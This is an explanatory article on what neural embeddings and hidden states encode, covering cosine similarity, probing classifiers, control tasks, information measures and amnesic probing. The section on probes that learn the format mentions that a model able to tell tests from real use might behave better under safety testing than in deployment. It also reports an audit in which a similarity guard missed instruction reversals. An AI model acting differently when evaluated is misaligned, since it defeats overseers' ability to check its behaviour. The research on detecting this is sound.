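# What learned neural representations encode and discard, as shown by probing and retrieval

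## What does it mean for a learned representation to encode or discard something?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing long lists of numbers called vectors. Training automatically adjusts the program's internal settings, called weights, over many examples until the outputs score well on some task. The vector or vectors that a network computes from an input are its representation of that input. Nobody decides beforehand what each number should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a representation holds. This matters in practice because a hospital that searches its notes by comparing vectors needs "fever" and "no fever" to have different vectors, and a company that stores vectors in place of confidential texts needs to know whether a thief could reconstruct the texts.

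### From text to vectors

A language model, the kind of network that predicts how a text continues, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. Each number selects a vector, and a stack of layers then transforms the vectors. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) follow passages of Dante through these steps in *The Life of a Token*. Each token's vector has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*.

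Most language models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in terms of a residual stream. This is the running vector at each token's position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward part works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the step in one line, here with words for symbols:

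new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position. In "The patient has no fever", the hidden state at "fever" starts out as the vector for that token alone, and after some layers it can also carry the fact that "no" came before. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities. What a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components remove information by reading a piece of the stream and writing back its negative.

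Search needs a more compact representation, a single vector of fixed size for a whole text, called an embedding. (Many researchers also call the token vectors or the residual stream "embeddings".) There are two common ways to produce one. The Romanian models in *Neurograf v1* (2026) average the final hidden states over all tokens, while the Persian search model in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) takes only the final hidden state of the last token. Both then scale the result to length one. Averaging can lose information, since many different sets of vectors have the same average.

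### Cosine similarity and the fever example

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

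A toy network whose embeddings have only two numbers might map "The patient has a fever" to (1, 0.001) and "The patient has no fever" to (1, −0.001). The products of the matching numbers add up to 1 − 0.000001 and the two lengths multiply to 1 + 0.000001, so the cosine similarity is about 0.999998. That is close to the maximum of 1, even though the sentences contradict each other.

Real embeddings have a milder form of the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about Fulbright grants. The sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 with its negation.

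### Training decides which differences matter

The size of that second number results from training. A model that learns to predict the next word gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "dog" lands nearer to "cat" than to "chair". Mentions of fever and of its absence also appear in very similar contexts, so their vectors are similar too.

Embedding models usually get a further round of contrastive training, which, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) puts it, pulls matched pairs together and pushes unmatched ones apart. In *Yalda-Embedding*, each query in a batch has one right document, and all the other documents in the batch count as wrong. For each query the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

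−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the query and its right document, the sum runs over every document in the batch, and τ is a constant, in this case 0.05. If the wrong documents are about knee surgery and asthma, the toy network can bring this loss down by getting the topic right, and nothing rewards a larger second number. *Neurograf v1* concedes a version of this about its own training pairs, which a model can partly match by shared vocabulary and names.

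If the batch includes "no fever" as a wrong answer to "fever", the loss between these two documents is about 0.693, the same as for a random guess between them, because their scores differ by only 0.000002, or 0.00004 after division by 0.05. Training can then lower the loss by pushing the two documents apart. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) did roughly this with real text encoders, using examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Scores on negation tests rose significantly, and general performance stayed comparable.

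Some training methods do not directly optimize cosine similarity. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) compares contrastive training with a method in which a second network must reconstruct the sentence from its embedding. That network can use small differences between embeddings as well as large ones, provided they are reliable, so an embedding could be excellent for reconstruction but poor for search.

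### Four senses of "keeps the information"

The claim that the toy network keeps the difference between fever and no fever could mean any of these:

1. The two inputs get different vectors.
2. A limited reader can tell them apart on new cases.
3. A similarity search tells them apart.
4. The model's own output depends on the difference.

A network can easily give different inputs different vectors. Most networks with random weights would do so, and the vectors can differ as little as (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a mild assumption that no two sentences share a vector, because sentences can be listed one by one while vectors fill a continuous space. Researchers have since proved a version of this for transformers, and The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* reports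 no shared vectors in its author's experiments. But rounding can make different vectors identical. If a database rounds the two vectors above to two decimals to save space, both become (1.00, 0.00), and the difference cannot be recovered from the rounded vectors.

A limited reader is usually a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a frozen representation. A linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the numbers, solves the toy case by checking the sign of the second number. A probe that had memorised the two vectors would also get both right, so the property is decodable only if the rule works on new cases, with "Her temperature is raised" also getting a positive second number and "She is afebrile" a negative one. Even then, the probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself learned in training, so *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,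 2021) discusses controls such as tasks with arbitrary labels.

Similarity search uses a representation more crudely than a linear probe does. Suppose a doctor's query has the vector (1, 0.001). The fever note with the same vector ranks first, but only two millionths ahead of the "no fever" note, whose cosine similarity to the query is 0.999998. A second fever note, in slightly different words, has the vector (1, 0.004) and a similarity of about 0.9999955, so the search ranks it below the "no fever" note. The linear probe classifies all three notes correctly.

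In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a guard, in actual use, that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing as the original. It did so only if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. The guard caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. This happens partly because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it faithfully. When Frias held the amount of shared wording fixed, the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal about 79 to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test sets had only ten pairs per condition, but the results are enough to refute the common view that embeddings cannot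 represent negation.

The clearest evidence that a vector can encode information that similarity search fails to use comes from images. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in one vector space so that a caption can retrieve pictures. It ranked photographs by similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Yet the step from the vector for "X" to the vector for "not X" pointed in a fairly consistent direction across objects, and that direction alone distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it 70% of the time. The vector therefore encoded the negation, but the part representing the object outweighed it in the similarity score. Amplifying the part of the caption's vector that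 the object did not account for raised the share of correct comparisons for negated queries from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the corresponding part of the vector pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help.

A network can also encode a distinction without using it. Suppose the toy network's next layer computes the logit for the word "paracetamol". If the layer multiplies the first number by 3 and ignores the second, the logit is 3 for both patients, and the distinction doesn't affect the output, however easily a probe can read it. If it multiplies the second number by 5,000 instead, the logits are 5 and −5, and a difference too small for search to detect determines what the model writes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes the same distinction between information, where a state correlates with something in the input, and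 use, where the state affects later processing. It also gives a starker example of why negation matters. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

A search can distinguish two inputs, or a model can use the difference between them, only if their vectors differ, because identical vectors get identical scores and lead to identical outputs. Few other inferences hold. A linear probe may fail to detect a difference that the model uses, because the model's later layers are far more powerful than a linear probe.

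### Mutual information

Information theory has its own measure of what one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces one's uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all patients have a fever, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit, which is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If the notes are accurate, the toy vector removes all of this uncertainty and so carries one bit about fever, while the rounded vector carries none.

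The data processing inequality states that processing cannot raise this quantity. If t is any computation on an input X, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

for anything Y in the world that one might want to know. A note that says only "fever" does not reveal whether the thermometer showed 38.2 or 39.5 degrees, and no number of layers will extract the reading. A network can of course bring general knowledge from its training, for instance that most fevers are mild. That makes for a better guess about this patient, but the note still contains nothing to tell one reading from the other.

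Pimentel and colleagues used the inequality to argue that, measured by mutual information, the vectors of BERT, a widely studied language network, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. Their argument assumes that BERT gives every sentence its own vectors, so that in principle a function exists that turns the vectors back into the sentence. Neither conversion can add information about grammar, so the two amounts must be equal. The same is true of any other network that keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information cannot show what training has achieved. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers instead study how easily the information can be extracted.

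A network does not have to lose information because it uses the ReLU, a common operation that sets every negative number to zero, although The Gradient's essay argues that it must. A layer that applies the ReLU to both x and −x keeps x completely, and in a transformer the residual stream also carries the input vector past the operation.

### Why processing can still help

The inequality holds for a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it lets such a reader use the information already there. The paper therefore proposes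 measuring usable information, relative to a stated class of readers. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly states that a transformation of the input creates no new information and "can only make existing information more usable".

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how far readers with limited computing power can differ from an ideal reader with no such limit. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule. The starting row determines the outcome, so the ideal reader would have no uncertainty about it. The models learned one rule quickly, learned another gradually, and made no progress on a third.

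Like decryption, a network that reads medical notes can make information already in its input easier to extract. "The patient has a fever and no cough" and "The patient has a cough and no fever" contain exactly the same words, so a reader that only counts words cannot tell which patient is feverish. Attention can connect "no" with the word it negates and write the result into one number, where a linear probe can find it. A further layer could multiply that number by 1,000, turning the toy vectors (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) into (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity would then be 0, and rounding to two decimals would no longer merge them. The multiplication adds no information, since dividing the same number by 1,000 restores the original vectors.

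The order of the steps matters, though, because if the rounding comes first, there is nothing left to multiply. "Discarded" can therefore mean that no method can recover the information, or only that the method being used can't. A failed search or probe looks the same in both cases.

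## What does a probe's accuracy show about a representation?

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and on the test cases as well as on the representation. When a probe scores 90%, the network may have computed the property, or the probe may have memorised which words go with which label or learned to recognise the layout of the text. Researchers have developed several checks to tell these explanations apart, and some high scores fall considerably when the checks are applied.

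### How to fit a probe

Researchers start with a trained model and keep its weights fixed. To build probes that detect harmful requests, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran each request through a language model, recorded the residual stream after one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens. This gave one vector per request, with between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates depending on the model. The next step is to subtract each coordinate's average over the training requests and divide by its standard deviation. This puts the coordinates on a common scale, so that those with the largest values don't dominate the fit.

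A logistic regression then turns the rescaled vector x into a probability:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w holds one weight per coordinate and b is an offset. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that harmful training requests get probabilities near 1 and harmless ones near 0, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The toy network in the previous section gave "fever" the vector (1, 0.001) and "no fever" the vector (1, −0.001). Rescaling turns the second number into 1 or −1 and the first, which never varies, into 0. A probe with a weight of 3 on the second number then gives fever a probability of about 95% for the first vector and 5% for the second, although the original vectors had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

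A probe must be tested on examples it was not trained on, and how the examples are split matters. Tsatsos's requests included "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Because such pairs share their alarming words, Tsatsos always held out a whole type of request for testing, together with its harmful counterparts.

Researchers usually repeat all this at every layer to find where in the network a property is easiest to read. The best of many layers will look good partly by luck, so the choice of layer should not depend on the test cases. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed 29 levels of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B for the emotion in short descriptions of events. They chose layer 11 using repeated splits of the training data, where its accuracy was 65.6%. They then tested that probe once on new descriptions, and it scored 63.6%. Accuracy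 was similar from layer 8 to layer 17 and fell towards the output.

A linear probe's score changes only when a representation moves along w, so the same probe can work on two models with quite different representations. Tsatsos trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models that a developer had retrained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.011 on the main test set. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

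Belinkov traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) put linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of image networks, and Conneau and colleagues (2018) probed sentence embeddings for simple properties such as tense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what network vectors contain. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material.

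### High compared with what?

Belinkov asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% for a hypothetical probe is high or low. It can be hard to tell, because always giving the most common answer sometimes scores well too. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) probed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Always giving the more common answer scored 78.3%, so a probe accuracy of 78% would not have been evidence that GPT-2 encodes this information.

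An untrained network is a more revealing comparison. Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values and probed it for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Always guessing the most common part of speech scored 12.6%, but a logistic regression probe scored 38.8% and a small neural network probe scored 47.9%. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn from its own training data which words are usually nouns.

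Hewitt and Liang found an even smaller gap with ELMo, a language network from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer labeled the part of speech correctly for 97.2% of words. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, but kept its trained word vectors as input, the same kind of probe got 96.3%.

### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

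| Representation and probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers, linear probe | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

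The large neural network scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it could have reached that score largely by memorising words. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much less able to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not help.

The control task also changes the comparison between layers. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but they also learn random tags more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the original word vectors. Layer 1's small lead may therefore come from probes that identify the word and output its usual part of speech. The same reasoning distinguishes layer 2 from the untrained layers, although their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. Words are much harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe on that layer must rely more on something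 the network computed.

A highly selective probe is not the right one for every task. In finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and a neural network 92.3%. The neural network scored even higher, 93.0%, on random rules of the same kind. Hewitt and Liang think the simple probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with the neural network having memorised more.

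A probe's accuracy on a control task, where it learns random tags for words, depends partly on the representation. Hewitt and Liang intended these tasks to be learnable only by the probe itself, which would make accuracy the same for every representation. But when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights, accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network. A probe must recognise a word to look up its tag, and trained vectors make words easier to recognise.

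Li and colleagues also tested a probing method of their own, and the two checks gave opposite results. They trained a string of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech, without a separate classifier. This method scored 94.3% with GPT-2's trained weights and only 13.1% with random ones, so it seemed to learn very little by itself. But it scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the three methods. Control-task accuracy is thus best understood as a measure of how easily a given probe can look up words in a given representation. That is still useful, because looking up words is the most likely shortcut to a good score on parts of speech.

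Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for other reasons. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that needs no training. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. Belinkov adds that control tasks are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

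### The case for the strongest possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If the aim is to measure the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is again the uncertainty beforehand, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average penalty, which for each case is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. A better probe has a lower penalty and gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can build. On this view, finding linguistic structure and learning the task are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which of them a probe has done.

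But this argument leaves probing with little to measure. Any network that keeps sentences distinct holds as much information about grammar as the text does, so a perfect probe would give the same result for every such network, and that result would describe language rather than any particular network.

Their own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared the language network BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. But in six of the languages BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it did clearly worse, leaving 0.36 bits where fastText left 0.23. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector determines the word, and the word determines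 its fastText vector. The probes could not learn to extract everything from limited training data. So even these powerful probes measured how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Measuring how easy a property is to extract

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed one. As Belinkov explains, they count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version of the method, the sender divides the cases into blocks. The first block's labels go out without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block, and so on. The total length is

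L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | vectors of block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of cases in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 notes with a yes-or-no label, and the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on those 100 notes gives the right answer a probability of 90%, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 237. With a second representation, the probe might give the right answer a probability of only 60% for the next 400 notes and 90% for the last 500, for a total of about 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so accuracy at the end of training would not show this difference.

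Two earlier results suggest that it is worth measuring how quickly a probe learns. Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech became more selective when trained on fewer sentences. They also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that trained and untrained networks scored almost the same when the probe had plenty of training data, but that trained networks scored much higher when it had little.

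The other reply comes from Xu and colleagues, whose example of the encrypted message appeared in the previous section. They fix a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information as

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average penalty that any reader in the family V can reach with the representation R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible reader, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the representation can increase this difference.

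Suppose a network represents fever by whether two numbers have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean fever while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean no fever. If all four vectors are equally common, the best logistic regression gives every note a fever probability of one half, so the usable information is zero for linear probes, but one bit for a small neural network. Adding a layer that multiplies the two numbers would raise the usable information for linear probes to one bit without adding any information about fever.

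Usable information depends on the chosen family of probes, and description length depends on the probe and the number of examples, so neither measure gives a representation a single score. But both make these choices explicit, whereas an accuracy figure alone does not.

### Can the words alone do as well?

Many properties are easy to guess from the words in a text, and a probe may do little more than that. Bollepally and colleagues probed for ten emotions, so chance was 10%. Some of their descriptions name the feeling or come close to it ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), while others do not ("Someone broke my window with a soccer ball"). A classifier that used only word counts, giving rare words more weight, scored 54.6%, and the best probe scored 63.6%. Word counts alone were therefore enough to get 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance.

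The remaining nine points, about 72 of the 800 test descriptions, may come partly from what the language model had already learned about words. It had learned from vast amounts of text that "petrified" is close to "terrified", while the word counter had to learn every word from 3,200 training descriptions. The nine points therefore don't necessarily show that the model works out how the writer feels.

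How much a probe improves on a text-only classifier also depends on the test set. Tsatsos first used prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests. On these, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. On a second set, written by other people, the text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.640, and the probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the requests in the second set that sounded harmful but were not, so they respond partly to the appearance of harm.

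*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested claims that a model's hidden states reveal whether it is about to answer correctly. Questions about recent events often distort such studies because models usually get them wrong, so a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei added obscure older questions, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only the question and labels such as its topic. On Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less, which was within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, it improved them by 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets. The hidden state also improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on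 Google's Gemma 2 2B.

When a probe beats word counts, the model's processing has made a property easier to extract. The information was already in the text, so a stronger text classifier might match the probe's accuracy. The case is somewhat different when the property is the model's own behaviour. Whether Gemma will refuse depends on Gemma as well as on the question. A text classifier can learn about Gemma only from examples, whereas the hidden state is part of the computation that leads to the refusal.

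### Probes that learn the format

A probe can have near-perfect accuracy on new cases and still have learned the wrong property, if two properties always occur together in the data. For example, several studies have trained probes to detect whether a language model is facing a test or a real user. This matters because a model that can tell the difference might behave better during safety tests than afterwards. The test prompts in these studies typically came from benchmarks, with numbered options and set layouts, while the real ones were casual messages, so the probes could have learned to detect the format instead.

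Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it is a test in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Devbunova had another language model rewrite casual requests as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a collection of test dialogues as tests in a casual format. Devbunova then trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests only, and a second on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

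| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect a prompt's format. It misclassified almost every prompt whose format did not match its purpose, and probes on other layers gave much the same result. Prompt length cannot explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the original two groups. Formal tone cannot explain it either, since the probe still classified requests as real when they were rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout.

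Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept is less certain. The probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and all the casual tests came from one collection. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise lines from that collection rather than a general concept of being tested. Evaluating it on casual tests from a new source would help to distinguish these possibilities.

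Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to remove such cues from the training data in advance. Models that take both images and text sometimes confidently answer questions about a picture they were not given, which researchers call a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens when the picture is there. They labelled an answer given with the picture a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and a non-mirage if the model said it could not tell without it. They then had each question rephrased four times and looked for questions whose versions produced both labels, which gave them pairs with the same picture and almost the same question but different labels.

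| Model and training data | Linear probe on the residual stream | Classifier of the answer's words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, unpaired | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, paired | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| Ovis2.5 2B, unpaired | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Ovis2.5 2B, paired | 72.2% | 64.9% |

Without pairing, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the answer beat the probe on both models, but with pairing the probe was more accurate. Pairing therefore removed many of the verbal cues. For Ovis, though, the word classifier still scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so the claim that the design rules out such cues is too strong.

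A probe on the difference between the model's vectors with and without the picture did much better, scoring 91.8% for Ovis and 77.4% for Qwen on the same paired data. But those vectors come from the same two runs that Ben-Levi and colleagues compared to produce the labels, which may explain part of the probe's success.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail for many reasons other than missing information. It may be too simple, as a linear probe is when fever depends on whether two signs match. It may have had too few examples, or the property may be in another layer or at another token. Early studies often took low accuracy as a sign that the information was missing. Belinkov quotes one of them: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

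A probe's accuracy also depends on chance in training. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) report in *DIRECTPROBE* that the accuracy of one classifier of preposition meanings varied by as much as 8% between training runs on the same data. They proposed studying the layout of the vectors directly. Their method merges neighbouring vectors with the same label into groups, as long as a group's region does not overlap with that of a group with another label. If each label has a single group at the end, straight boundaries can separate all the labels.

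For 17 parts of speech, the representations from four of the five networks formed exactly 17 groups. Those from the fifth, RoBERTa-large, formed 1,487, so no linear probe could separate the labels perfectly, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training words. A linear probe can therefore miss structure in principle yet lose almost no accuracy on a given task. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a more flexible probe.

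A probe's failure to find a property is more informative if the same probe finds other properties in the same vectors, which shows that the set-up works, and if a model trained directly on the text can predict the property, which shows that the labels are learnable. The property is then probably hard to extract from that representation. Showing that no method could recover it would require showing that the vectors do not depend on the property at all, as in the fever example after rounding.

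### Predicting the representation from the properties

Accuracy also does not show how much a property shapes a representation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. At the best layer for each, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These are different tasks with different numbers of possible answers, so the scores do not show which property shapes the vectors more. A probe for one property may also rely on another that is correlated with it. For example, many words are almost always used as the same part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may rely on word identity.

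Shen and colleagues turned the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the network's vector from a list of known properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its grammatical role. They measure its error as the unexplained variance:

UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variation of the vectors) = 1 − R²

A value of 0 means that the properties predict the vectors perfectly, and 1 means that they predict nothing. The researchers then leave out one set of properties and fit the regression again. The rise in error measures what that set contributes beyond all the others.

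In the basic version of wav2vec2, leaving out the speaker raised the error less than leaving out either the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements, even though the speaker was very easy to identify. Shen and colleagues also tested a version trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, leaving out the speaker brought the error close to 1, while leaving out the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers well above chance, even though they made up a negligible part of the variation.

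The method also helps answer whether probes for grammar merely detect words. In BERT and in the speech networks, leaving out either the words or the grammatical properties while keeping the other raised the error, though leaving out the words raised it more. Grammar therefore contributes information beyond what fastText's representations of the words provide.

These comparisons depend on how the researchers describe each property. A property described with more numbers, or in more detail, can explain more variance for that reason alone. The regression is linear, so it may miss nonlinear relationships, and it covers only the properties included in it.

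A property can also be important to a model's output while accounting for little of the variance in its representation. Suppose that the first number in the toy network's vectors is 1 for half of all notes and −1 for the rest, depending on the topic, while the second is still 0.001 or −0.001, depending on fever. Fever would then account for about a millionth of the variance, yet a linear probe could read it perfectly, and a later layer could base its output on it. Leaving a property out of an encoding probe changes only the probe, so testing whether the model depends on the property requires erasing it from the representation itself.

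## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers edit the hidden states at one layer to remove information about a chosen property, run the remaining layers on the edited states, and measure how the output changes. If the model was using the property, its output should get worse. The edit is difficult because it has to remove the property completely without changing anything else.

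### Deleting one direction

The simplest edit removes the direction that a linear probe reads. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, and h is a hidden state, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Suppose h is (3, 1) and ŵ is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · ŵ is 2.6, so the edit subtracts (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of any edited vector with ŵ is 0, so the original probe now gives all inputs the same score. This edit is called a projection.

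In the toy network, the vectors are (1, 0.001) for fever and (1, −0.001) for no fever, so the probe's direction is (0, 1). The projection turns both vectors into (1, 0). If the next layer multiplies the second number by 5,000 to get the logit for "paracetamol", the logits change from 5 and −5 to 0 for both patients, which shows that the model was using the distinction. If the next layer uses only the first number, the projection doesn't change the logits.

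### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on BERT, which learns to predict words from their context. One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, projected out its directions and trained another probe on the result, repeating this until a probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. A probe for 12 parts of speech has 12 weight vectors, so each round removes 12 directions.

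Researchers removed six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 numbers each. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output, and it got about 94% of words right. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as they had removed for each property.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
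|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

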